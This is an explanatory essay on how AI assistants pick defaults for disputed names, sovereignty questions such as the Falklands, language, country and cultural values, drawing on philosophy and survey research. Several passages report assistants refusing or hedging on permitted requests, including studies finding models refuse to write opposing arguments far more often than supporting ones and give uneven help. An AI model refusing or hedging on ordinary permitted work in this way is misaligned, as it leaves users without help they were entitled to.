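# How AI assistants should choose and disclose defaults when no neutral option exists

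## Why some choices cannot be left neutral

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. Most requests leave something open. Someone who asks how many litres are in a gallon has not said whether they mean the American gallon (3.79 litres) or the British one (4.55), so the assistant has to assume one, give both, or ask. Its default is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has told it what to do.

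Choosing between US and imperial gallons matters little, and a user who gets the wrong one can correct it in a sentence. Other defaults are harder because every available option favours somebody. Even an assistant designed to be fair has to call a disputed place by some name and put one view first when comparing two.

### Whose islands?

Suppose a user types "¿De quién son las Malvinas?" ("Whose are the Malvinas?"). The Malvinas are the Falkland Islands, a British overseas territory of about 3,500 people some 300 miles off the Argentine coast. Argentina claims them in its constitution and fought a war with Britain over them in 1982, and President Javier Milei revived the claim in a prime-time address in September 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about UK-controlled Falkland Islands after Argentina's president stakes claim* (2026). The assistant has no location for the user, no earlier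 conversation and no instructions, so the user might be in Buenos Aires, Madrid, Miami or Stanley, the islands' capital. Any substantive reply has to use a language, a name for the place and a legal frame, put one claim first, and give each side some amount of room.

The language of a question can affect the substance of the answer, even when the choice of reply language seems easy because the user wrote in Spanish. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a test that covers 251 disputed territories and asks, in each claimant's language and in English, which country the territory belongs to. According to the summary of that work in *We're Cooked!* (2026), models systematically favoured the country whose language the question was in. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) gave models conflicting news texts in five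 languages. The models mostly ignored the conflict and confidently asserted one answer, and they tended to prefer information in the language of the prompt. A user in Madrid may therefore get an answer that leans towards Argentina merely because Argentines also speak Spanish.

The default name for the Falkland Islands depends on the language. "Malvinas" signals a side in English, but it is what most people say in Spanish. Even *Why the Falkland Islands are British* (Pascoe, 2026) refers to "the Malvinas, as they are called in Spanish". An assistant that replied in Spanish about the "Islas Falkland" would seem to be correcting its user.

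An assistant describing the dispute over the Falkland Islands has to put one side's claim first, and the other side's history then reads as an objection to it. ABC News describes the islands as British since 1833. *Self-determination lies with the Falkland Islanders, and sovereignty lies with the UK* (Walters, 2026) starts in 1765, "before the Argentine Republic even existed". An Argentine account would also use 1833, but as the year Britain expelled the Argentine authorities.

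The legal frame matters more than any of this. Walters rests the British case on self-determination, the residents' right to decide. On that view, the 2013 referendum, in which all but three voters chose to stay British, nearly settles the matter. Argentina appeals to territorial integrity and says it inherited Spain's title. It regards the residents as a population that Britain implanted, so the vote counts for little. Reporting only who controls the territory can also count as taking a side. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), a benchmark that includes the Falklands question, gave its annotators a passage describing Ceuta as a Moroccan city under Spanish sovereignty. The model answer labelled the passage's viewpoint "Spain", on the grounds that the phrase showed who currently controls the city.

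An AI assistant that gives each side of the Falklands dispute equal space must still decide how many sides there are. If the islanders get their own paragraph alongside Britain and Argentina, two of the three paragraphs support British rule. Including them in Britain's paragraph treats the people who live there as a minor part of a dispute between governments.

### Refusing and hedging

Declining to answer can still favour one side. On 28 November 2026, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg, found by 18 votes to 3 that it lacked jurisdiction over Argentina's request to halt Sea Lion, an oil project. Most of Argentina's claims required the judges to decide who has sovereignty over the "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)", which lie south of the project, as MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) reports. ITLOS's *Case concerning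 hydrocarbon exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026) uses neither name for the islands in its title. The judges had a sound legal reason to stay out, but the United Kingdom can now go ahead with the project, with drilling due to start in March 2027, as the Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion* points out. Argentina can still argue its case before a separate arbitral tribunal.

An assistant's refusal works the same way, though the stakes are smaller. It leaves the user to rely on what they already believed or on the first search result, and it withholds undisputed facts, such as who runs the islands today.

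Assistants more often avoid choosing by hedging. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) asked ChatGPT about several disputed regions and found that it repeatedly said a solution depends on the "willingness of all parties to engage in dialogue". That answer isn't neutral on the Falklands, because Argentina has asked for negotiations over sovereignty for decades, while Britain declines to hold them unless the islanders want them. Speaking for Britain, Foster (2026), in *Falklands*, told a United Nations committee that Britain had "no doubt about its sovereignty". A call for dialogue therefore comes close to repeating Argentina's demand. In a dispute where the state in possession was the one offering talks, the same call would lean toward that state.

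Tests of even-handedness can miss all this. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a grading scheme that treats declining both sides' requests as symmetric, so an assistant that refused everybody would score perfectly. Developers do not want such an assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help.

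### Neutral in aim, in procedure, in effect

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and some of their distinctions help here. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished three senses of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. A policy is neutral in aim if nobody adopts it to make one outlook more successful than another. It is neutral in effect if it should produce no unequal effects "relative to an appropriate baseline", as Patten puts it in *Liberal Neutrality*. Rawls thought his own theory of justice was neutral in aim, though not in procedure or effect.

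An assistant might describe every territorial dispute by naming the state in control first and then each rival claimant, with two sentences for each. Applied to the Falklands, this rule is neutral in aim, because nobody wrote it to help Britain. It is also fairly neutral in procedure, since it mentions no country and applies to Ceuta in the same way, though a strict critic would object that putting control first already treats possession as what matters most. It is far from neutral in effect, because it always puts the holder of the territory first, and Britain holds the Falklands. Alphabetical order would put Argentina first in both English and Spanish, where the United Kingdom is the *Reino Unido*. A coin toss would even out the order across many users, but each user would still see one claimant named first.

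Neutrality of aim is also rather easy to achieve. In Patten's example, a government gives the majority religion official status to make the state look more legitimate. Its legislators take no view on whether the religion is true, so their aim counts as neutral, but most people would still call the policy plainly non-neutral. An assistant that repeated the official position of its user's country simply to keep its maker out of trouble would also count as neutral in aim.

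Joseph Raz set a stricter standard for neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes him as saying that a person is neutral only if they can affect the parties' fortunes, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Raz denied that this kind of neutrality is the same as fairness. In a case he borrowed from Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to intervene in a dispute. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out or helps both equally. An assistant that gives two sentences each to two governments and to 3,500 islanders is giving the same kind of equal help.

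Raz's second objection concerns the baseline. During a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, Uruguay had no dealings with either. Suppose it could have supplied a commodity useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If withholding the commodity hinders the country that lacks it, then doing nothing is not neutral. Yet most people would say that Uruguay broke its neutrality if it started to supply one side in wartime. Raz held that the answer depends on the baseline and that no baseline is uniquely rational. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations fix the baseline, and that because neither side was counting on Uruguay, doing nothing was neutral. Iwasa answers that rational people in the same circumstances can expect different things, which seems right for the Spanish question. A reader in Buenos Aires and a reader in Stanley have different but reasonable ideas of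 what an unslanted reply would contain.

Neutrality gets harder with more parties, as Iwasa shows with a numerical example. If one citizen wants a good at level −4 and another wants it at level 6, the state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no level is equally far from all three. The state could get nearer to neutrality by supplying 1,000, which none of them wants. Vague replies about dialogue are somewhat similar, because they stay about equally far from every position but help almost no one.

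Assistants may still have good reason to aim for neutrality even when they can't fully achieve it. Patten treats neutrality as an important consideration that others can outweigh, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible but can be approximated.

### Questions that have an answer

An assistant does not need to be neutral on every question about the islands. The United Kingdom administers them, and the tribunal in Hamburg did not award them to anyone. An assistant that wrote "some say Britain administers the islands" would create false balance, which means giving views equal space when the evidence for them is very unequal.

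One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that both governments agreed on every document and date. They could still disagree about what to call the place, whose claim to state first, and whether self-determination outranks territorial integrity. More evidence cannot settle those choices. Whether British settlers were on the islands in the 1760s is a matter of record, but Walters's claim that British sovereignty dates from 1765 draws a contested legal conclusion from a datable event. The question about the gallon has an exact answer once somebody picks the country.

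The user's question, "Whose are they?", is mixed in the same way, because it can mean who controls the islands or who has rightful title to them. Britain controls them, and a good reply states that plainly. No international court has ruled on title. For decades American governments recognised Britain's de facto administration while staying neutral on the competing claims. An assistant can do the same, but it still has to decide whether to put control or title first.

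### Where a model's defaults come from

An assistant has many defaults that nobody chose. The earliest come from the training text, from which a model learns which names, facts and arguments usually appear together in each language. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models from nine developers to write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each supposedly neutral text fell between the same model's for and against texts. They could predict one model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well from the average of the other ten (a mean correlation of 0.61). Rival companies are unlikely to have agreed on such a pattern, so overlapping training text is a plausible explanation, but it is not proven. Every model received the same translated prompts, and their wording may account for part of the similarity.

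Human ratings also shape defaults. Developers ask people to compare alternative replies, then train the model to produce replies like the ones those people prefer. If raters prefer a diplomatic tone, the model learns to be diplomatic by default, even if nobody wrote a rule about territorial disputes. This may be why ChatGPT repeated the same formula from region to region.

A behaviour document is a developer's published account of how its models should act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model could in theory work out from general principles how to discuss politics, but that doing so each time would make it less predictable, so the document sets defaults. In Anthropic's document for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith put more weight on judgement than on rules, and accept that this makes behaviour somewhat less predictable. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully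 reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude.

The last source of defaults is the system prompt, text that the model maker or an operator places ahead of the conversation. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on a model and can change the model's defaults within the maker's limits. An Argentine schoolbook publisher could instruct its tutoring assistant always to write "Malvinas", and a British one could require "Falklands". Users often cannot see these instructions, so a pupil may not be able to tell whether the name came from the publisher or from the training text.

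OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and a higher level beats a lower one. Its word for an operator is "developer".

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override a default at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | OpenAI, by system message |
| Developer | Operators, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Operators, explicitly |
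| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Users or operators, explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Users or operators, explicitly or by context |

The bottom two rows matter most for the Spanish question. If a rule to present both claims were set at guideline level, context such as the user's history could be enough to override it, whereas at user level somebody would have to ask the model to depart from it. OpenAI also promises that, in its own consumer products, personalisation and localisation will not override anything above guideline level unless the law requires it.

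Anthropic likewise distinguishes three parties whose instructions count: itself, operators and users. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it uses a chain of command because, if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reason to leave defaults open to change, but not a basis for choosing them.

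### Why defaults matter

Users can often change a default they dislike by asking, but research on forms and enrolment schemes suggests that many will not. The best-known case is organ donation. Sign-up rates reach the high nineties in countries that ask people to tick a box if they refuse to be donors, and are far lower in countries that ask them to tick a box to become donors.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-out design with an opt-in one. Pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was 27 percentage points. These effects are large for the field; a comparable analysis of healthy-eating nudges, such as smaller plates, found an effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

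The effects varied widely around that average, though. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Nearly all of the variation (98%) came from differences between the studies rather than sampling chance.

Psychologists propose three reasons why people stick with defaults. People may read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may keep it because switching takes effort. Or they may treat it as the status quo and judge the alternatives against it, so that anything they would give up feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each cause. Higher ratings for endorsement and status quo went with larger default effects, but higher ratings for ease did not. The researchers warn against reading much into the result for ease, because the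 ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Real policies do vary this. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

Time to think may also matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts the variation in the results with earlier descriptions of default effects as "law-like". In its experiments, defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial one or none when they had longer.

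In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein generalized from this kind of research that some influence is unavoidable, because whoever designs a form has to start people somewhere. The usual counterexample is a form that makes everyone choose. An assistant can do the same by asking the user a question, and that works for gallons. But if it asked users which country's version they wanted for the islands, it would still have to name the islands and list the versions in some order.

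### What does not carry over from pension forms

A pension form shows its alternatives. An employee can see the box and untick it. Someone who asks about the Malvinas gets one account of the matter, usually with no sign that the assistant could have begun in another century or under another legal principle. People cannot opt out of a choice they do not know about, which is a reason to suspect that conversational defaults are stickier than the pension figures imply. (Whether announcing a default weakens it is a separate matter.)

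Other differences make an assistant's defaults weaker than a pension plan's. Asking a second question takes seconds, much less effort than the paperwork for leaving a pension plan. Users can also reread a reply at leisure, and having more time seems to weaken defaults. Prior opinions probably weaken them too. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and speculate that people hold consumer preferences less firmly. If that is right, an Argentine veteran of the 1982 war will hardly notice which claim to the islands comes first, but a teenager in Madrid who has never thought about them might take the first claim as the truth.

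Of the three causes, endorsement probably carries over best to AI assistants. A pre-ticked box only implies its designer's recommendation, whereas an assistant states its account outright. Defaults on forms have less effect on people who doubt the designer's intentions, and trust should matter in the same way for assistants.

The outcome also differs, because the pension studies measured what people signed up for, while a reply about sovereignty mostly changes what people believe, if it changes anything. The figure of 0.68 therefore does not estimate how far an assistant's opening sentence moves opinion. It applies more directly when the assistant acts for its user. An assistant that fills in a customs form or sends an email has already picked a country name, and that name stays unless the user checks it.

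## The language and country an assistant assumes

Someone uploads an employment contract written in English and asks, "Is this contract enforceable?" *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) uses this question as an example of missing context, because nobody can answer it without assuming some country's law. Suppose the contract bars the employee from joining a competitor for a year after leaving. California voids nearly all such clauses, Florida enforces many of them, and Indian law generally voids them once the job has ended. English is used in all three places, so the assistant can't tell from the user's language which law applies.

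Any reply will also have a language, a variety of that language and a set of cultural norms. The language is usually easy to choose, since most people want an answer in the language they wrote in. The variety is harder, because a short message often contains no clue to it. An assistant replying in English has to choose between "labour" and "labor", and one replying in Spanish has to address a group as *vosotros*, as in most of Spain, or *ustedes*, as in Latin America. The assistant also has to assume a country and its norms, such as whether career advice should treat a job move as the employee's own decision or the whole family's. A model doesn't necessarily settle these things in that order, or separately.

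Kazeev and Phan list four ways to supply the missing context: the rough location that an internet address reveals, the earlier conversation, the language of the question and, best of all, asking the user. Products that remember past chats can use those too. Each signal can mislead. An internet address shows where the user is now, but they may be travelling. Language is an even weaker clue. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, point out that Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish each span countries with different values, and that many people need English for work but would rather not express American values in it. OpenAI limits how far localisation may change the behaviour of its own products.

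When there is no signal of the user's language or country, or the product ignores it, the model falls back on what it learned in training. Kazeev and Phan note that legal tests for language models centre on English and often on American law. They therefore regard defaulting to American law as a by-product of how developers train and test models, not a neutral choice.

### Neutral text in sixteen languages

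Even when the choice of language is obvious, the language of a reply can change its content. BorderLines, the set of questions about disputed territories, gave early evidence of this, but its questions were multiple-choice, as Amayuelas and colleagues note. People rarely give an assistant a list of claimants to choose from, so the results are weak evidence of what assistants write in ordinary prose.

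In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas and colleagues studied ordinary prose across 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral, about 74,000 in all. Each passage in a set of ten came from a different prompt. A prompt might ask for a news article supporting environmental policies, for example, or a report criticising them.

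The researchers then built a separate scale for each combination:

1. Three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processed every passage.
2. A simple classifier learned to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages in that language.
3. The classifier scored the ten neutral passages. If it gave a passage a probability *p* of belonging with the "for" side, the score was 2*p* − 1, which runs from −1 (against) to +1 (for).
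4. The researchers standardised the scores and averaged them into one "neutral point".

This design doesn't need an outside definition of the political centre, because in both English and Thai it compares a model's neutral text with the model's own arguments for and against. The drawback is that the scale changes if a model's case against is more forceful in one language, so the neutral point can move even when the neutral text stays the same.

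The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 11 models. Zero is the average for each topic across all 16 languages, and a positive number means that the neutral text was closer than average to the case in favor.

| Topic | Arabic | Chinese | English | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.71 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.96 | +0.13 |
| Immigration | +0.43 | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.18 | +0.24 |
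| Healthcare | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.70 | +0.22 | +0.01 |
| Public transport | +0.06 | +0.81 | −0.23 | +0.18 | −0.42 |
| Renewable energy | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.08 | +0.03 |

The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy, at 1.67 units. On public transport, Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart, in the same direction for all 11 models. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Neutral English text, for example, was closer to the case for democracy than neutral text in the average language, but closer to the case against on immigration and healthcare. A developer therefore cannot correct the problem with a fixed adjustment for each language. Language mattered most for democracy and gender and least for renewable energy, but whether the researchers had classed a topic as value-laden or technical did not predict the size of the effect.

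Their main finding is that language explains 62% of the systematic variation in neutral points, about five times as much as the choice of model (12%), with topic accounting for the rest. But systematic variation made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences among the ten prompts within each combination of language, model and topic, and removing the randomness from the models' output barely changed that share. So how a user phrases a single request probably matters more than the language they use, though across millions of users, language matters more than which company's assistant they chose.

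Some of the language effect may come from translation, because a single model translated the prompts once into each language. Amayuelas and colleagues measured the effect of replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym, such as "about" with "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. To explain the whole language effect, translation would have to be considerably more disruptive than a change of synonym, which seems unlikely but not impossible. Human ratings of single passages matched the scale only loosely, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, whereas two English-speaking raters correlated with each other at 0.64. The match was better for topic averages (0.51 to 0.77), so the grid as a whole is more reliable than any one score in it.

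The design also used only one version of each language, including Portuguese and Arabic, so it cannot show whether a user in Lisbon gets text with a different slant than a user in São Paulo.

The models rarely refused. Of the 790 refusals that Amayuelas and colleagues verified by hand, 554 were to write the case against, 194 to write the case for, and 42 to write neutrally, which is 2.86 "against" refusals for each "for" refusal. Three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen-Plus) produced 84% of the refusals, while Gemini-3-Flash and Mistral-Large produced none. The 2.86 ratio does not measure a lean to the left or right, since "against" could mean opposing democratic governance, gender policies or buses. But someone looking for the opposing case, perhaps to prepare for a debate, will be refused more often than someone looking for the supporting case.

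The imbalance went beyond outright refusals. An AI judge compared replies to matched requests for the two sides and found the help uneven in 14.5% of pairs, nearly always favoring the "for" side. Replies arguing against also contained more hedging. The imbalance was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change in every model. The measured rate of uneven help depends heavily on the judge, though. On the same set of pairs, one judge rated 85.9% even-handed and another 97.2%.

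### Whose values the answers resemble

Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether text in each language drifts towards the values of its speakers. They compared their neutral points with the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples of people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work since the 1980s. They found no reliable match on any of the 11 topics they could compare, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

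Researchers more often put the survey's questions to a model directly. Tao and colleagues used ten of the questions, on topics such as trust in other people, respect for authority and whether abortion can be justified. A standard statistical method reduces the answers to two scores, which place each country on a map. One score runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The researchers asked five GPT models to answer as an average human being, placed the models' answers on the same map, and measured their distance from each of 107 countries and territories.

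When asked to answer as an average human, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The other models were also closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues then told each model that it was a person born and living in a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan to 0.36 and its average distance from all countries from 2.42 to 1.57, but raised its distance from Finland to 2.43. The instruction reduced the distance for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model.

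Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that such results depend too much on how researchers ask the questions. They tested five leading models of the time on questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Listing the same options in reverse order, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also told the models to answer as people from a given country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and humans was about six times that between humans in different countries. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice, so people in another country were still a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model told to answer as one of its citizens.

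Khan and colleagues retested a claim that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The original experiment had forced the model to choose. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so the apparent ranking of nationalities was largely a result of the forced choice.

The broad Western lean has held up better than the exact positions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with 12 models, most of them small or old. All ten that answered enough questions to be placed, including Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half. But changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country in Tao's study, and another by only 0.11. For 42% of pairs of model and question, the noise from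 wording and random sampling exceeded the typical difference between models. Such a map can support the claim that a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan, but not that it is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands.

Both of these results, like Tao's, came from questions in English, so the Western lean may partly reflect the language of the test. Nguyen and Ahmad also got refusals on the questions on which cultures differ most. Llama3.1-8B did not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, did not answer questions about national pride.

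A developer's nationality is a poor guide to whose values its model reflects, either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared small models from the United States, Poland and China with survey respondents in those three countries. No model fitted its home population best, and the Chinese model's fit to Chinese respondents was the worst of all nine pairings. Extra training on the groups that the Polish model matched worst reduced its overall mismatch by 17%, but its worst-matched groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. Calling the default "Western" may also overstate how well it represents people in the West. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted survey respondents worldwide into five types by their values and found current models closest to the rarest type, which covers 10.5% of people.

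### What naming a country changes

A prompt can indicate a user's country in several ways, with different effects. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in four versions: the question translated with no country mentioned, a statement such as "I am from Jordan", an instruction to answer as if from Jordan, and a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer. They measured the gap between each answer and the real survey responses on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline was the model's answer in English, which had a gap of between 0.31 and 0.37.

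Translation alone changed the answers, by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but it hardly brought them closer to the speakers' views. Three of the four models moved slightly further away. "I am from" narrowed the gap by at most 0.04, and for Qwen it widened it a little. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, whose three country prompts performed about equally. GPT-5.4 and Gemini closed about a fifth of the gap that way. (No model could have closed all of it, since a single answer cannot match a population that disagrees with itself.)

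Language alone changes an assistant's answers without making them more representative. An assistant that receives a message in Arabic has good reason to reply in Arabic, but it can infer little about what the user believes.

The improvements were also uneven. The models adjusted well on religion and often on gender roles, where national differences are well known, but poorly on trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy. They improved least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions moved further from people's real answers. Gemini declined to answer many questions when the prompt named a country, especially in Arabic, so the users whose views differed most from its default were among the most likely to get no answer.

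Newer models estimate national averages more accurately. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to survey questions. On a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre, the models' estimates lay 0.49 to 0.62 units from a given country's real position when no country was named, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it was named. Earlier work, including *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), had found that models' estimates for different countries clustered near the middle. The four newer models mostly kept countries about as far apart as they are in the survey.

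The models' pictures of each country were out of date, though. On average, Gemini's most closely matched a point 4.5 years before the country's latest survey, and Claude's a point 7 years before. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. Four of the five countries and territories that the models placed worst were in East and South-East Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

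These results answer part of Khan's objection, because asking a model for percentages gives steadier results than asking it to pick an answer in character, and Daryani and colleagues averaged ten attempts at each question. But they measured how well a model can describe Jordanians, and a model can do that accurately while its unprompted advice still suits Finns. The doubts about stability still apply to that unprompted advice.

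### Assume, guess or ask

In the contract example, an assistant that always assumes American law will be fast and predictable, and it will suit its many users in the United States. Users elsewhere will get a confident answer about the wrong legal system, and those who know least about the law are the least likely to notice. Even assuming American law does not settle the question about this clause, because the outcome differs between states.

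Guessing from signals does better on average, but its errors are harder to predict. A user in Dubai may have a contract under English law, and a student in London may be asking on behalf of a parent in Lagos. The best evidence is often in the document itself, since many contracts name the law that governs them. An assistant should check for such a clause before it looks at the user's internet address, though local employment law can override it.

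Asking avoids most of these errors at the price of a delay. Kazeev and Phan rank it first, without testing it against the alternatives. Whether they are right depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right, *L* the harm from a wrong answer and *c* the nuisance of a question. Asking is better when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the guess is right nine times in ten. If a wrong answer about the contract would be a hundred times as bad for the user as being asked a question, guessing is on average ten times as bad as asking. If using the wrong gallon in a soup recipe is only five times as bad as being asked, guessing is on average half as bad as asking. These numbers are invented, but the rule explains why an assistant that asks about everything would be as badly designed as one that never asks. An answer that opens with "Under California law" lets the user catch a wrong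 assumption, which lowers *L* and makes guessing more acceptable.

The question has to be one the user can answer. Someone who has never thought about jurisdiction may be unable to answer "Which jurisdiction governs the agreement?", but can answer "Where will you be working?", which provides most of the same information. Some gaps are not worth a question. Kazeev and Phan include date formats, levels of formality and dietary assumptions among these, and would match them to the user's surroundings. They make one exception, for units of measure, because they consider imperial units "an offense against science and common sense". They are presumably half joking, but by their own reasoning an assistant should give an American cook measurements in cups.

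### Local conventions and basic values

Even if an assistant should adopt the user's date format and legal system, Kazeev and Phan argue that it should not treat "bribery is fine here" as a basis for advice. They want every assistant to meet a fixed minimum standard, which is to pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, it should adapt freely, in substance as well as style. For example, it should respect a culture's reliance on family in old age and should not give individualist career advice to people who don't think that way. Where populations weigh growth against conservation differently, it should set out the range of reasonable views.

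Their case rests on surveys of what people think and do. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten respondents say that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. They do not blame national character, and they cite similar findings from richer countries, such as the 68% of Europeans who agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They argue that people adapt sensibly to bad institutions, and that an assistant that helped them adapt further would strengthen the institutions most of them would like to escape.

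Kazeev and Phan separate the floor from other values by asking whether a standard can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Facts determine whether a statement is accurate, and results determine whether advice was competent. An assistant is honest if its statements match its own estimate of what is true. Lawfulness, in their sense, means applying rules predictably and to everyone, not obeying every statute. They accept that critics can call this list a product of the Western Enlightenment, but reply that a standard's origin matters less than whether it has such an outside check.

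Defenders of cultural adaptation can reasonably answer that an assistant that declines to adapt still isn't neutral, because it keeps the values it already has. Judging by the maps, those are the values of a fairly unusual minority. Tao and colleagues worry about how this affects what people write with the assistant's help. Someone in Amman who asks for help with a letter to an elder may send one that is more informal and individualistic than they intended, and the elder will attribute that to the writer. Requiring the assistant to be accurate, honest and lawful doesn't prevent this, because the letter meets all three requirements.

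The proposed test also works poorly for the cases most central to the paper. The paper says that gender roles, unlike facts, have no outside check. Yet it also says that an assistant may adapt on any value where no such check settles the matter, provided that it remains accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Together, these statements seem to let an assistant adopt local views on gender roles, which is plainly not the paper's intent. One possible reply is that competence rules this out, since advice based on rigid gender roles leads to worse lives. But that requires deciding which results count as worse, and the paper concedes elsewhere that where people dispute the goal, choosing the measure of success is itself a legitimate value tradeoff. The test works well for bribery, where the harm to impartial rules is fairly clear, but less well for family life, where much of the real disagreement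 between cultures lies.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on agreement instead. Its annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional, and then whether people within that scope share a recognised legal, scientific or moral standard. If they do, a good answer follows that standard. If they don't, a good answer respects local law and feeling, includes the missing viewpoints and avoids pushing one side. This handles family life better, but it gives up the protection that Kazeev and Phan wanted. Where a region's law and majority opinion both condemn same-sex relationships, the scheme could class the matter as a regional consensus and count a dissenting answer as faulty.

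Both proposals are also about cultures, while an assistant talks to one person at a time. The user in Amman may be a devout grandmother or her atheist grandson, and the survey average describes neither of them. Either could correct a factual error about the law, but a wrong guess about their values is more personal, and the grandson may have come to the assistant because he wanted to hear something other than the local view. That is a reason to use the inferred country for the law, the holidays and the emergency number, but to rely on what the user has said or asked for when the subject is religion or family duty. The assistant can still tell the grandson accurately what most Jordanians think.

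## Choosing between contested names and terms

After an assistant has settled on a language and a country, it still has to choose between contested names, even for users who didn't ask about the dispute. If someone in Texas asks for a paragraph about hurricanes, the answer will name the sea that the United States government has called the Gulf of America since January 2025 and that most of the world calls the Gulf of Mexico. If someone is planning a trip to Northern Ireland, the answer will name the city that nationalists, who want a united Ireland, generally call Derry and that unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, generally call Londonderry. Each of these names is a loaded term, meaning a word or name whose use signals a side in a dispute.

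### What a less loaded word costs

An assistant can sometimes avoid a loaded term by using a different word, but the substitute is usually less clear or less accurate. Place names are the hardest to replace because they do little except identify a place. "The sea between Florida and the Yucatán" is accurate, but readers have to work out what it refers to, and the place of birth on a passport form has to be a name.

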